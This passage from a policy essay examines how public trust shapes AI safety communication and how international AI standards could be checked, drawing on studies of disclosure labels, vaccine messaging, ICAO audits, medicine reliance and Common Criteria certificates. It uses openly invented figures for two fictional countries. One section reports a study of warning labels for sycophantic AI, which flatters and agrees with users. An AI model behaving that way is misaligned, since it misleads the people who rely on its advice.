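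Distrust of foreign powers made little difference to support for military AI. In Germany, support was 0.04 points lower for each extra point of trust in Russia on a seven-point scale, so otherwise similar Germans at opposite ends of the scale would differ by only about a quarter of a point. The results were similar in Finland, Italy and Spain. In the US and Britain, people who trusted the US more were slightly more supportive. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere. People's views of AI in general mattered far more, and support rose by 0.45 points for each extra point of belief that AI benefits society. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support.

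The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China and the US, although Britain was the only country where average support (3.89) fell below 4, the middle of the scale. So the pledge that Bessent described addresses the military use that people like least, but there is little sign that they would punish a government for breaking it.

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One of their explanations is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may also think their country can't do without it. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for an arms race as well as for a treaty. But the researchers surveyed people only once and didn't ask about treaties, so the results can't show whether warnings have either effect.

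People also distinguish between a country's ability to build AI and its trustworthiness. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them a clear majority thought China was ahead of the US in AI (The Next Web, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). But respondents trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by models from Japan and then the US. Another survey found that trust in both American and Chinese leadership was falling (Ruberry, 2026, *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*).

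Inspectors from only the two leading AI powers would be unlikely to convince other countries, even if both powers were satisfied. Partly for this reason, the IAEA recruits inspectors from many countries. It also lets governments refuse individual inspectors, which makes inspections easier to accept but gives governments a way to obstruct them. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and the agency couldn't overrule the decision.

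## Explaining AI safety to publics that trust and publics that do not

Even when inspectors and auditors do their work well, someone still has to explain the results to the public. Suppose a health ministry learns that a medical chatbot is generally reliable but gets one in twenty questions about drug doses wrong. The ministry warns people to check doses with a pharmacist, but the warning will work only if people notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it.

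People's trust in the ministry affects all four steps, and high trust doesn't always help. Someone who trusts the ministry may skim its notice because she assumes officials would never allow a dangerous chatbot. Someone who distrusts it may read the notice closely to find the catch, or ignore everything the ministry sends. A trusting reader may take "generally reliable" to mean "safe", while a distrustful one may take it as an evasion. Trust helps people believe the warning, but it can also stop them from acting on it if they think the authorities have everything under control.

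The main danger is therefore complacency in countries where most people trust the institution giving the warning, and dismissal where most people don't. People who dismiss the warning aren't necessarily careful with AI. In the invented figures given earlier, Corvenians distrusted their civil service but trusted AI more than Halvians did. A Corvenian who dismisses the ministry's warning may go on asking the chatbot about doses, just as a complacent Halvian would.

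The table uses more invented figures to show how the steps combine.

| | Halvia | Corvenia |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 50% | 70% |
| Of these, understand it | 80% | 60% |
| Of these, believe it | 90% | 40% |
| Of these, check their doses | 40% | 80% |
| Share of all users who check because of the warning | 14% | 13% |

The warning does about equally badly in both countries, but the remedies differ. If 60% of Corvenians who understood it also believed it, the share who act on it would rise from 13% to 20%. Most Halvians who understand it already believe it, so convincing the rest would add less than two points. Getting 60% of the believers to act would raise the Halvian share from 14% to 22%. These estimates treat the steps as independent, but people who read a warning are probably also more likely to follow it.

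### Noticing and understanding

Whether people notice a message depends a good deal on where it appears. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, a report by Trusting News, which advises journalists on earning trust, describes a project in which ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland labelled stories they had produced with the help of AI. Trusting News also ran two experiments with Americans. More than 80% of participants said they noticed a label in the sidebar or at the bottom of an article. If the label appeared only when readers moved the cursor over it, 44% noticed it, and for translated articles only 26% did. Moving a warning out of a hidden menu could therefore nearly double the number of people who notice it, even if no one's opinion of the speaker changed.

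Apparent distrust can also be confusion. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and 61% said key information was missing. People may find it easier to blame unclear communication than to admit that a rumour persuaded them, but with figures this high, clearer writing would probably have helped.

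People can also understand a message but think it covers more than it does. Some news organisations attach "content credentials" to photographs, using technical specifications from an industry coalition called C2PA. The credentials record an image's origin and edits, but as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out, they don't establish that the image truthfully represents real events. An unedited photograph of a staged riot would have a clean record. Trusting viewers are probably the most likely to overlook this limit.

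### The cost of admitting to AI use

Honesty can make a speaker less credible. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, analysts, artists and investment funds. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% if the professor admitted to grading with AI, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% if the designers disclosed it.

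Students in the grading experiment trusted a teacher who used AI less than one who used a teaching assistant (Glessmer, 2025), so they don't seem to object simply to a teacher handing over work. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the accepted way. Gentler wording didn't prevent the loss, even when the speaker said that a human had reviewed the AI's work. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some.

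Participants lost even more trust if a third party exposed the AI use, so whether a company benefits from hiding it depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, for example, a company that cares only about its reputation will gain on average by hiding its AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. That chance is probably lower in less open countries, so a voluntary disclosure rule would work worst where people most need it.

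These experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, rather than trust in the AI itself. They also gave people a reason to doubt but little evidence about how well the AI performed. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) says it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

It is also unclear how the penalty varies between countries, because the disclosure experiments that Lucau and colleagues reviewed all used American, Dutch or British samples. In the Trusting News project, 42% of readers who answered a survey after seeing an AI label said they were less likely to trust the story, while 30% said they were more likely to. Readers who already distrusted the news media reacted more negatively. If the same is true of countries, disclosing AI use will damage a speaker's credibility most where she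 has the least. But the respondents were volunteers, 92% of them white and most with university degrees, so they can't represent the Brazilian public.

### Labels that raise trust in three countries

Content credentials increase trust, unlike disclosures of AI use, which reduce it. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, describes an experiment with 6,114 adults in Norway, the UK and the US in late 2024. Each participant saw previews of six news articles, three from a highly trusted outlet in their own country and three from a less trusted one. In the UK, these were the BBC, trusted by 62% of people, and The Sun, trusted by 15%.

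The researchers showed the photographs with no label, with a small logo, with a summary of the source and date, or with a full record that included edits and verification. On average, the labels made the images seem more transparent and credible and increased people's trust in the outlet.

A likely reason the results differ is that the labels gave readers good news, that a photograph was real and its history traceable, whereas a disclosure of AI use confirms what many readers fear. So whether transparency increases trust may depend on what people learn from it.

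The experiment also shows that a label can reassure readers with little verification. Where details of an image's history weren't public, the researchers made up plausible ones, and they used standard placeholder text for the edits. This was reasonable for an experiment, but readers couldn't tell the real details from the invented ones. A dishonest outlet could probably have gained trust in the same way.

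ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment in which labelling science posts as AI-generated lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones. Such labels could make people worse at deciding what to believe without changing their average level of trust.

### Openness in the Netherlands and South Korea

*The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in each of two countries, with 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. Some students visited web pages about a government policy, while a control group saw none. The Dutch pages covered local air pollution, and the Korean pages covered the national government's efforts against identity theft. All the students then rated the competence, honesty and benevolence of the government body responsible for that policy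 from 1 to 5.

The table gives the average ratings for competence. An asterisk marks a clear difference from the control group.

| What the students read | Dutch control group | Dutch readers | Korean control group | Korean readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full account of how officials made a decision | 3.38 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 1.73* |
| A balanced account of the policy's good and bad sides | 3.22 | 3.02 | 2.37 | 1.97* |
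| Good results | 3.15 | 3.23 | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Bad results | 3.15 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 1.87* |

Openness made Korean students think their government was much less competent, unless the news was good, and it barely changed Dutch opinions. It didn't clearly improve ratings of honesty in either country, although one might expect openness to show that a government is honest.

The researchers chose the two countries because they differ on measures of national culture. South Koreans score higher than the Dutch on power distance (acceptance of unequal power) and on long-term orientation. The researchers argue that people who depend on a powerful government are more disturbed to learn of its shortcomings. Another possible explanation they give is that the Dutch are used to open government and critical journalism, so little in the pages surprised them.

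Trust could matter too, since Korean students in the control groups rated their government's honesty at 1.7 to 1.9, while Dutch students rated theirs at 3.1 to 3.2. But two countries are too few to separate the effect of trust from that of culture or the history of open government. The topics and levels of government also differed, and the groups were small, with 14 to 19 Koreans in each group that read about good results, bad results or nothing. The experiments show that the same kind of openness can have very different effects in two rich democracies, but not why.

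For AI, this means that a regulator might lose public trust by publishing a full and honest account of how it approved a chatbot. If the approval was careless, the regulator deserves to lose that trust. If it was as careful as anyone could expect, the regulator may need to explain what a normal approval looks like, so that people who have never seen one don't mistake ordinary disagreements among experts for incompetence.

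### Frank statements about vaccines

Vaccine research offers better evidence on whether people punish an authority for admitting a product's faults. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this in 2021 on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Participants read messages that were either open or vague about vaccines' features.

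According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Openness about neutral or positive features increased support for the vaccine. Vague reassurance lowered both acceptance and trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. Petersen thinks this happens because people who sense evasion suspect that officials are misleading them.

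An authority may therefore have to give up some immediate uptake to keep its credibility for the next message. Lower uptake of COVID-19 vaccines was harmful because most people were better off vaccinated. For AI products, lower uptake may do no harm, since a frank warning that stops people from asking a chatbot about drug doses has worked as intended.

Petersen and colleagues found that openness builds trust, while Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that it has no effect or damages trust. This may be because the Danish and American experiments compared a frank statement with an evasive one, while the Dutch and Korean experiments compared information with no information. People who have read nothing about a policy aren't thinking about its failures. A regulator that has to speak about a faulty AI system should probably be frank, but one that could keep quiet may be tempted to. Its silence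 could later be exposed, though, and none of these vaccine or government experiments measured that risk.

A trial with UK adults in April 2021 compared balanced information about COVID-19 vaccines with a message meant to persuade people to take them. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results. Sceptical readers may find it easier to believe someone who mentions the disadvantages.

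### Complacency in Singapore

High trust caused problems of its own early in the pandemic. Wong and Jensen (2020), in *The paradox of trust*, argue that people who think their government is competent, caring and open may underestimate a danger and see little need to protect themselves. They tracked social media and held online focus groups in Singapore from January to April 2020.

The Singaporean government had tried to prevent this by stressing how serious things could become, an approach Wong and Jensen call "defensive pessimism". It wanted to prepare people for future restrictions. IPUR, a risk research institute at the National University of Singapore, notes that people who felt more anxious during the 2003 SARS outbreak were more likely to take precautions. Even so, perceived risk and compliance stayed low.

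Wong and Jensen call their assessment preliminary, and they did not have a less trusting country to compare with Singapore. Singapore also had relatively few cases until late March, so some of the calm may have been reasonable. But Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *COVID-19 and the double-edged sword of trust* cites another study in which people with high social trust considered the disease less severe. The same article acknowledges that trust had generally helped societies through earlier crises. Trust probably helps most when the authorities can solve a problem themselves or need people to follow a clear order, and least when everyone has to judge risks on their own.

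A regulator can test a chatbot before its release but can't check every answer it gives, so users mostly have to catch wrong answers themselves. Singaporeans have unusually high confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, so they may assume that an approved chatbot needs no checking. Nobody has yet tested whether they do.

### When people believe a warning and ignore it

Warnings about AI often change people's opinions more than their behaviour, whether or not they trust the source. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on sycophantic AI, which tends to flatter users and agree with them. One group saw no label, and others saw a notice that they were dealing with an AI, that it might be sycophantic, or that it might be sycophantic along with a description of the effects.

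The plain AI notice did not measurably change people's perceptions. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the AI's moral judgment by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are real but small, since a drop of 0.18 would put a typical warned person at about the 43rd percentile of people who saw no warning. Warned people also thought the AI was less objective and were less likely to want to use it again, but the warnings had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

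Other experiments had similar results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults thought an article was less accurate if it had an AI label, but the label had few wider effects.

A general warning leaves people to work out which answers are wrong. Someone can believe that chatbots flatter their users and still find a particular compliment convincing. A news experiment suggests that more specific information may do better. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers who saw a detailed account of how journalists had used AI trusted the news less and were less likely to subscribe than those who saw a one-line notice or none. They also checked the article's sources most often. Although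 a newspaper might call that a failure, it is closer to a success for anyone who wants calibrated trust, because the readers relied less on the label and more on the evidence.

More detail doesn't always reduce trust. In a Trusting News experiment, readers had more confidence in the news organisation when labels explained how and why journalists had used AI and that a person had checked the result, though still less than readers who saw no label. The kind of detail probably matters more than the amount, because an explanation that a human checked the article reassures readers, while a list of everything the AI did may not.

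### Edelman's advice

Edelman, a public-relations firm that publishes an annual survey of trust, advises businesses and governments in high-trust markets to deploy AI responsibly and offer straightforward evidence of its benefits. In low-trust markets, it advises them to rebuild confidence in the institutions behind AI. Edelman also wants people to try AI for themselves, because it considers experience the fastest way to build trust.

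Edelman uses "high-trust" to mean that people trust AI. In its late 2025 poll of five countries, 87% of Chinese and 67% of Brazilians said they did, compared with 39% of Germans, 36% of Britons and 32% of Americans. But Brazil scores low on trust in both strangers and government, so a ministry that used either measure would treat it as low-trust and do the opposite of what Edelman suggests.

The experiments give little support for focusing on benefits where trust is high. Evidence of benefits would probably increase use, since openness about positive features raised support for vaccines in Denmark and the US. But people who already trust AI, or the government that approves it, mostly need to hear about AI's limits and what they should check. Singapore's government deliberately made its warnings gloomy and still struggled to persuade people to take precautions, which a campaign about benefits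 would have made harder.

Edelman's position is better supported for low-trust markets. The experiment on certification seals found that confidence in the issuer matters, but evidence may help in these markets too. Vox Pop Labs' *Designing Evidence Infrastructure to Measure Trust in Media* reports that people found claims more credible when they also saw information from peer-reviewed research, and that those with the least initial trust changed their minds most. This is the firm's own study, and it concerned news rather than AI, but its findings agree with the British vaccine trial and with the Bayesian calculation in which an audit changes the most minds among doubters who believe the auditor. If anything, Edelman should offer more evidence to sceptics and more warnings to enthusiasts.

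Experience is a poor guide to rare errors. If a chatbot gets one in twenty dose questions wrong, someone who asks ten has a 60% chance of seeing no mistake, and she may not recognise one if it occurs. Her trust will grow whether the answers were right or she missed an error. People can also have good reason to distrust something that has never harmed them, as when a diner avoids a restaurant that failed a hygiene inspection. Edelman overlooks this when it calls distrust largely "anticipatory or imagined" because only 18% of people who reject AI report a bad experience with it.

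Edelman is paid to help organisations improve their reputations, so it has an interest in presenting distrust as a communication problem. Its article also concludes that business should take the lead. Across the five countries, 46% of people were comfortable with business using AI and 34% with government using it. The figures may well be right, but better communication would not have fixed Gujarat's pollution audits before the regulator changed how it paid the auditors.

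### Whether tailoring messages is manipulation

Adjusting a safety message to people's level of trust may seem underhanded. A ministry that measures how suspicious its citizens are and words its message accordingly could be trying to produce a reaction instead of giving reasons. Trusting citizens would be especially easy to exploit, because they are less likely to ask what the ministry has left out.

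The usual reply is that the facts stay the same and only the messenger, the channel and the amount of detail vary. Halvians and Corvenians would both learn that the chatbot gets one in twenty dose questions wrong, that nobody knows how it performs on rare drugs, and that they should ask a pharmacist. Halvians might see a short warning each time they ask about a dose, which should make them less complacent. Corvenians might get the test results from a patients' group that helped run the tests. Doctors do something similar when they explain the same diagnosis to an engineer and to a frightened child.

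This is a good reply, but it depends on what counts as the same facts. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports an online experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. Some read older text from the CDC, the US public health agency, which clearly stated that vaccines don't cause autism. Others read the agency's 2025 version, which emphasised that a link could not be ruled out. Those who read the newer version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to have them. Scientists can hardly ever rule out a link completely, so one could defend the newer wording as literally true, but it gave readers a less accurate picture of what researchers know.

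A ministry should therefore compare both the wording of each version and what people believe after reading it. It could ask Halvian and Corvenian readers how often the chatbot gets doses wrong. If one group says one in twenty and the other says almost never, the messages differ in substance even if every sentence is true. The same test would separate acceptable defensive pessimism from scaremongering. Officials may reasonably alarm people who underestimate a danger, but not beyond what the evidence supports. They should also publish every version where anyone can read it.

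The choice of messenger needs similar care. Lucau and colleagues cite surveys in Denmark and Romania in which people trusted schools and healthcare providers that use AI more than they trusted technology companies and government regulators. A pharmacist could therefore be a good messenger in both countries, and she also knows about doses. A famous footballer might persuade more people, but their trust in him has nothing to do with medicine, so the ministry would be using his popularity to avoid giving evidence. The pharmacist should still see the test results before she speaks and be free to disagree with the ministry in public.

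People also need different information depending on whether they have a choice. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* points out that some countries treat vaccination as an individual medical decision that requires informed consent, while others allow governments to mandate it. Similarly, people who know the risks of a medical chatbot can decline to use it, but an applicant for sickness benefit can't decline the agency's fraud detector, so she needs to know how to challenge its decision. In Corvenia, where many people would use that information, a ministry might be tempted to leave it out of its letters and say it was simplifying the message for a suspicious audience. That would be manipulation, even if the rest of the letter were accurate.

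## Four ways to apply one standard in different societies

A ministry can word its warnings differently for Halvians and Corvenians, but governments that want one AI standard for both countries also have to decide which of the standard's four layers (requirement, evidence, assessor and signal) will be the same in both. There are four main designs.

| Design | Requirement | Evidence | Assessor | Signal |
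|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules and checks | Same everywhere | Same everywhere | One international body | Same everywhere |
| Common requirements, varying checks | Same everywhere | More where the risk is high or the local assessor has a poor record | Local, with outside help where needed | Varies |
| Mutual recognition | Same for all members | Same on paper | Any member's assessor | A certificate that all members accept |
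| Separate standards with a translation table | Varies | Varies, but companies can reuse some of it | Varies | Varies |

Aviation, medicines, computer security and AI itself each offer an example, though none is a pure case.

### Identical checks in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel, and each country's aviation authority applies them to its airlines, airports and pilots. Since 1999 ICAO has audited those authorities to check whether they have the laws, staff and procedures to inspect aircraft properly, but it leaves the inspections to them.

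The auditors use the same questions in every country. There were 790 from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. A country's score is the share of the applicable questions on which it can show satisfactory evidence.

Countries need little trust in each other under this design, but they all have to trust ICAO and let its auditors in. Governments postponed ten visits between 2022 and 2024, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports seven postponements in 2025. ICAO's members pay for the audits through its budget, although ICAO (2025) says the audits now depend more on voluntary contributions, including experts lent by governments.

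Across 159 countries, the average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Countries improved more at preparing for oversight than at carrying it out. Scores for having laws, regulations, an authority, qualified staff and guidance rose by 9.6 points on average, while those for licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems rose by about 3.7. Some authorities may also be tailoring their preparations to the audit, since ICAO found that guidance for inspectors of air navigation services often mirrored the audit questions instead of explaining what to verify and how.

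In repeat audits over ten years, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15, which ICAO interprets as a tendency to improve. But for 2022 to 2024 alone, it counted 25 rises averaging 11 points and 17 falls averaging 17, a very slight net fall.

Fatal accidents have declined since the audits began, even though traffic has grown. ICAO acknowledges that better technology contributed too. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) found that countries' fatality rates were related to their compliance with ICAO standards, but also to their GDP and population. A rich country can afford both good inspectors and new aircraft, so the relationship doesn't show how many accidents the audits prevented.

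ICAO still uses the same questions for every country, but it no longer checks every country in the same way. In the cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO required every member to host an audit at least once, and by the end of that year it had audited 93% of them, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. ICAO now chooses countries by risk, based on their earlier results, their air traffic and their progress in fixing problems. Between 2022 and 2024 it carried out 36 full audits, including those of the US and China, and gave shorter audits, limited to priority questions, to Singapore, Italy, the UK, Brazil, Australia and Czechia. At that rate, full audits of all 193 members would take 16 years. Scores can therefore become very old, and ICAO's new head of monitoring said in 2026 that the agency should explore time limits on them.

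For the benefits tool, an international body would put the same questions to the Halvian and Corvenian regulators and require the same tests. Those tests would have to be strict enough for Corvenia. A test on past cases works in Halvia, but Corvenia's tool would pass it by copying its investigators' prejudices. Requiring outsiders to review fresh cases would catch this problem, but Halvia would then pay for a review it needs much less.

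### Varying checks in medicine

Many countries don't have enough specialists to assess every new medicine. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore encourages reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends that national authorities concentrate on work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as monitoring side effects and overseeing local factories and distributors. IMDRF (2026), a playbook from an international forum of medical device regulators, recommends reliance for devices too, because regulators and assessors are short of resources.

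A medicine should be safe, effective and well made in every country, but national regulators differ in how much of the checking they repeat. A weaker regulator can rely more on others' checks while it builds up its own staff. WHO helps by rating national regulators on a four-level maturity scale. In 2018 Tanzania's became the first in Africa to reach level three, which WHO considers a stable and well-functioning system.

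In WHO's collaborative procedures, a manufacturer agrees to let the national authority see confidential assessment and inspection reports, and the authority aims to decide within 90 days. One version covers medicines already approved by "stringent" regulators (WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018)). For diagnostic tests, WHO counted 41 participating authorities and 38 registrations, which took 71 days on average. That is fewer than one registration per authority, though the count may cover only part of the scheme's life. These figures measure speed and use, not whether patients in those countries get safer tests.

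A regulator that relies on another's assessment has to trust the other regulator's competence and honesty. It also has to be sure that the product on sale is the one the other regulator assessed. APACMed (2026), an industry association's report on reliance for medical devices, treats this "sameness" as one of the essentials. Sameness would be harder to establish for AI, because identical software can behave differently on another country's data.

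Manufacturers' fees usually cover much of the original assessment. The relying country avoids most of that work but still needs staff to read the reports and monitor the product. The main danger is that one regulator's mistake spreads to every country that relies on its assessments. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, companies sold the sedative thalidomide in dozens of countries, and it caused severe birth defects. The US largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at its Food and Drug Administration, wasn't satisfied with the evidence and kept asking for more. If she had relied on the European approvals, there would have been many more victims.

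Suppose an AI standard let a benefits tool flag at most 5% of honest applicants. The tool in Halvia and Corvenia flags about 4%, if the agencies' figures are right. Halvia's records are reliable, so outside reviewers might check a random sample of 150 honest applicants there. In Corvenia, where the records are suspect, they might check 1,500. At €100 a case, the reviews would cost €15,000 in Halvia and €150,000 in Corvenia, compared with €300,000 for full reviews in both. The requirement would be the same in both countries, but Corvenia's check would cost ten times as much, so it matters whether Corvenia has to pay for it.

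### Mutual recognition of security certificates

A government that buys a firewall can't easily examine its code, so it may look for a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. A laboratory tests the product against a written set of security claims, and a national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Other countries that have agreed to recognize these certificates accept them without repeating the tests.

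According to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*, the arrangement had 36 members by August 2025. In 2023 only 18 members issued certificates, and the five newest members (Jordan, Belgium, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus) joined only as users. The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because demand was low and it thought testing individual products was becoming less relevant. New Zealand stopped in 2021. Both still accept other countries' certificates.

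This design depends on trust between states, which has limits. The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance. The original arrangement of 2000 covered certificates up to level four, but the 2014 version covers them only up to level two, unless the product meets requirements that members wrote together. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, explains that other members recognise a higher certificate only up to the limit. European countries recognise higher levels among themselves. So countries can accept basic checks from a large group and demanding ones from a smaller group they trust more.

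The manufacturer chooses the laboratory, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors, and pays for the evaluation, which can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The national agency's review should make this less harmful, but Anderson and Fuloria warned in *Certification and Evaluation* that certification can become "security theatre". Some certified products have had embarrassing flaws. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering bank card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and inserting a paperclip (described in Patel, *SoK*, 2026).

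There is some evidence that more thorough evaluation helps. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched about 5,400 certificates to a public database of software vulnerabilities and found known vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, a lower bound because the matching misses some. Products with higher levels of assurance had less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28) but hardly fewer of them (−0.02). Since manufacturers choose the level, some of the difference in severity may come from the kinds of products and companies that seek higher assurance.

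Certificates can also cross borders more easily than warnings. In 2017 researchers discovered that faulty software on some widely used security chips let attackers work out secret keys. A June memo to all EU members named two vulnerable products, both with German certificates. Estonia's national identity card had a French certificate and a different chip, but the same faulty software. The Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were affected until September, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues found that even their search tool would have missed the card without an expert's help.

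AI would make this worse because it changes quickly. Patel, who used to evaluate products in an American laboratory, points out that a Common Criteria certificate covers one version in one configuration. When the manufacturer fixes a security hole, customers may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. Evaluators also check products against lists of what they must and must not do, and nobody can write such a list for everything a machine-learning system might do.

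If companies can choose where to apply, mutual recognition also protects customers only as well as the weakest country's assessors do. Suppose assessors in nine countries pass 5% of unsafe products and those in a tenth country pass 50%. If companies apply at random, 9.5% of unsafe products get through. If every company with an unsafe product applies in the tenth country, half get through, and customers in all ten countries see the same certificate.

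If Corvenia accepted Halvia's certificate for the benefits tool, Corvenians might well trust it more than one from their own regulator, just as Greeks might trust an EU certificate more than a Greek one. But the Halvian assessor would have tested the tool on Halvian applicants, so the certificate would be almost no evidence about a version trained on Corvenian cases. Mutual recognition could still cover features that don't depend on local data, such as the tool's security and logs.

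### A translation table between Singapore and the US

In 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit that companies use to assess their AI systems against 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight. Companies run technical tests for some principles and answer questions about their procedures for the others. In October 2023 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the US standards agency NIST published a "crosswalk", a table matching AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which lists 72 detailed outcomes. A Singaporean company that has documented how staff can overrule its AI can use the table to find which outcomes the document supports, then reuse the document for an American customer.

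Neither government has to trust the other much, because neither promises to accept the other's conclusions. The approach is cheap to start, since the governments pay to draw up the table and each company pays for its own tests. It is harder to extend, because ten countries would need 45 tables to match every pair of standards, or ten if each matched its own standard to a common reference text. Someone also has to update the tables whenever a standard changes, and the White House wants NIST's to change.

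The table can also make two texts look more alike than they are. Both cover fairness, but AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark for it, and NIST lets companies decide how much risk they will tolerate. Two companies could therefore produce matching documents even if one's hiring tool treated women much worse than the other's. There don't seem to be published figures on how many companies have used the crosswalk or how much work it has saved, so its benefits are plausible but unproven.

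If Halvia and Corvenia each had its own standard, the company could use a table to see which of its Halvian documents the Corvenian ministry would accept. The table might show that both standards cover accuracy, but only Halvia's limits how many honest applicants the tool may flag. A Corvenian journalist would find that gap useful, but it would not help an applicant whose payment is late unless somebody then changed the Corvenian standard.

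### Whether extra checks stigmatise poorer countries

If the number of checks depends on the local assessor's record, poorer countries will probably get most of the extra ones. The requirement would be the same for everyone, so this objection is about the evidence and the assessor, but the extra checks may do harm if people take them to mean "unsafe".

Aviation shows that the worry is reasonable. At the end of 2024, ICAO had unresolved "significant safety concerns" about Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe, most of which are poor countries. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a public page of country scores, explains that a concern means the government isn't overseeing safety well enough, and doesn't necessarily mean that an airline or aircraft is unsafe. Many travellers won't notice the distinction, so a careful airline could lose business because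 of its government.

But a public score also gives a government something to improve. Nigeria scored 70% in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), and 91% after a follow-up visit in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*. South Africa went from 91% to a preliminary 95% and ranked eighth in the world, as the lawyers Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher report. Follow-up visits focus on earlier failings that the country says it has fixed, so they tend to raise scores, and the regional averages are better evidence. Between 2014 and 2024, ICAO's score for surveillance rose from 34% to 46% in eastern and southern Africa and from 75% to 77% in Europe and the North Atlantic.

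A scheme should also assign countries to tiers by how well their regulators perform. WHO's label "stringent" in practice covered regulators in a fixed group of mostly rich countries, defined by their links to an international body on drug standards. WHO has been replacing it with a list based on performance, and the first three countries on that list, in 2023, were South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland. An AI scheme should publish its criteria and let any country ask for a new assessment. It should also fund the extra checks with a levy on AI companies. Otherwise Corvenia would pay €150,000 for having a weak regulator, which would leave it with less money to build a better one.

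### Whether lighter checks invite abuse

If Halvia gets lighter checks, a dishonest company has a reason to launch its worst tool there. A trusting public may be slow to notice, as in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. This objection also concerns the evidence and the assessor, but the danger here is too little checking.

Checks should depend on the assessor's record and the risk of the system, not on how trusting the public is. Even when an assessor has a good record, a smaller sample misses more problems. Suppose the benefits tool actually flags 8% of honest Halvians, above the 5% limit. A review of 150 honest applicants would still show a rate within the limit about one time in twelve. With 1,500 applicants, that would almost never happen.

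Small samples also produce false alarms. A tool that flags 4% of honest applicants, and so meets the requirement, would fail the 150-person check about a quarter of the time. Failing should therefore lead to a full review rather than a ban. Regulators could also choose some Halvian tools at random for a full review, so that no company could count on a light one. They could end Halvia's lighter status after a few years unless it qualifies again. ICAO's shorter audits are a reasonable model in one respect, because Italy and the UK still had to answer the questions most relevant to safety.

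These precautions work best against companies that weigh the risk of being caught. They do less about a good regulator that slowly becomes careless, because its reputation will stay good after its work gets worse. An expiry date on the regulator's status helps only if the people who renew it look at new evidence.

### Who writes a common standard

A standard that everyone follows may reflect the priorities of the few countries that wrote it. The Common Criteria grew out of earlier American, Canadian and European standards, and later members mostly accept certificates issued elsewhere. Rich countries and large companies can also send people to years of committee meetings. This objection applies mainly to the requirement, but also to the assessor, because countries with established laboratories get the testing business.

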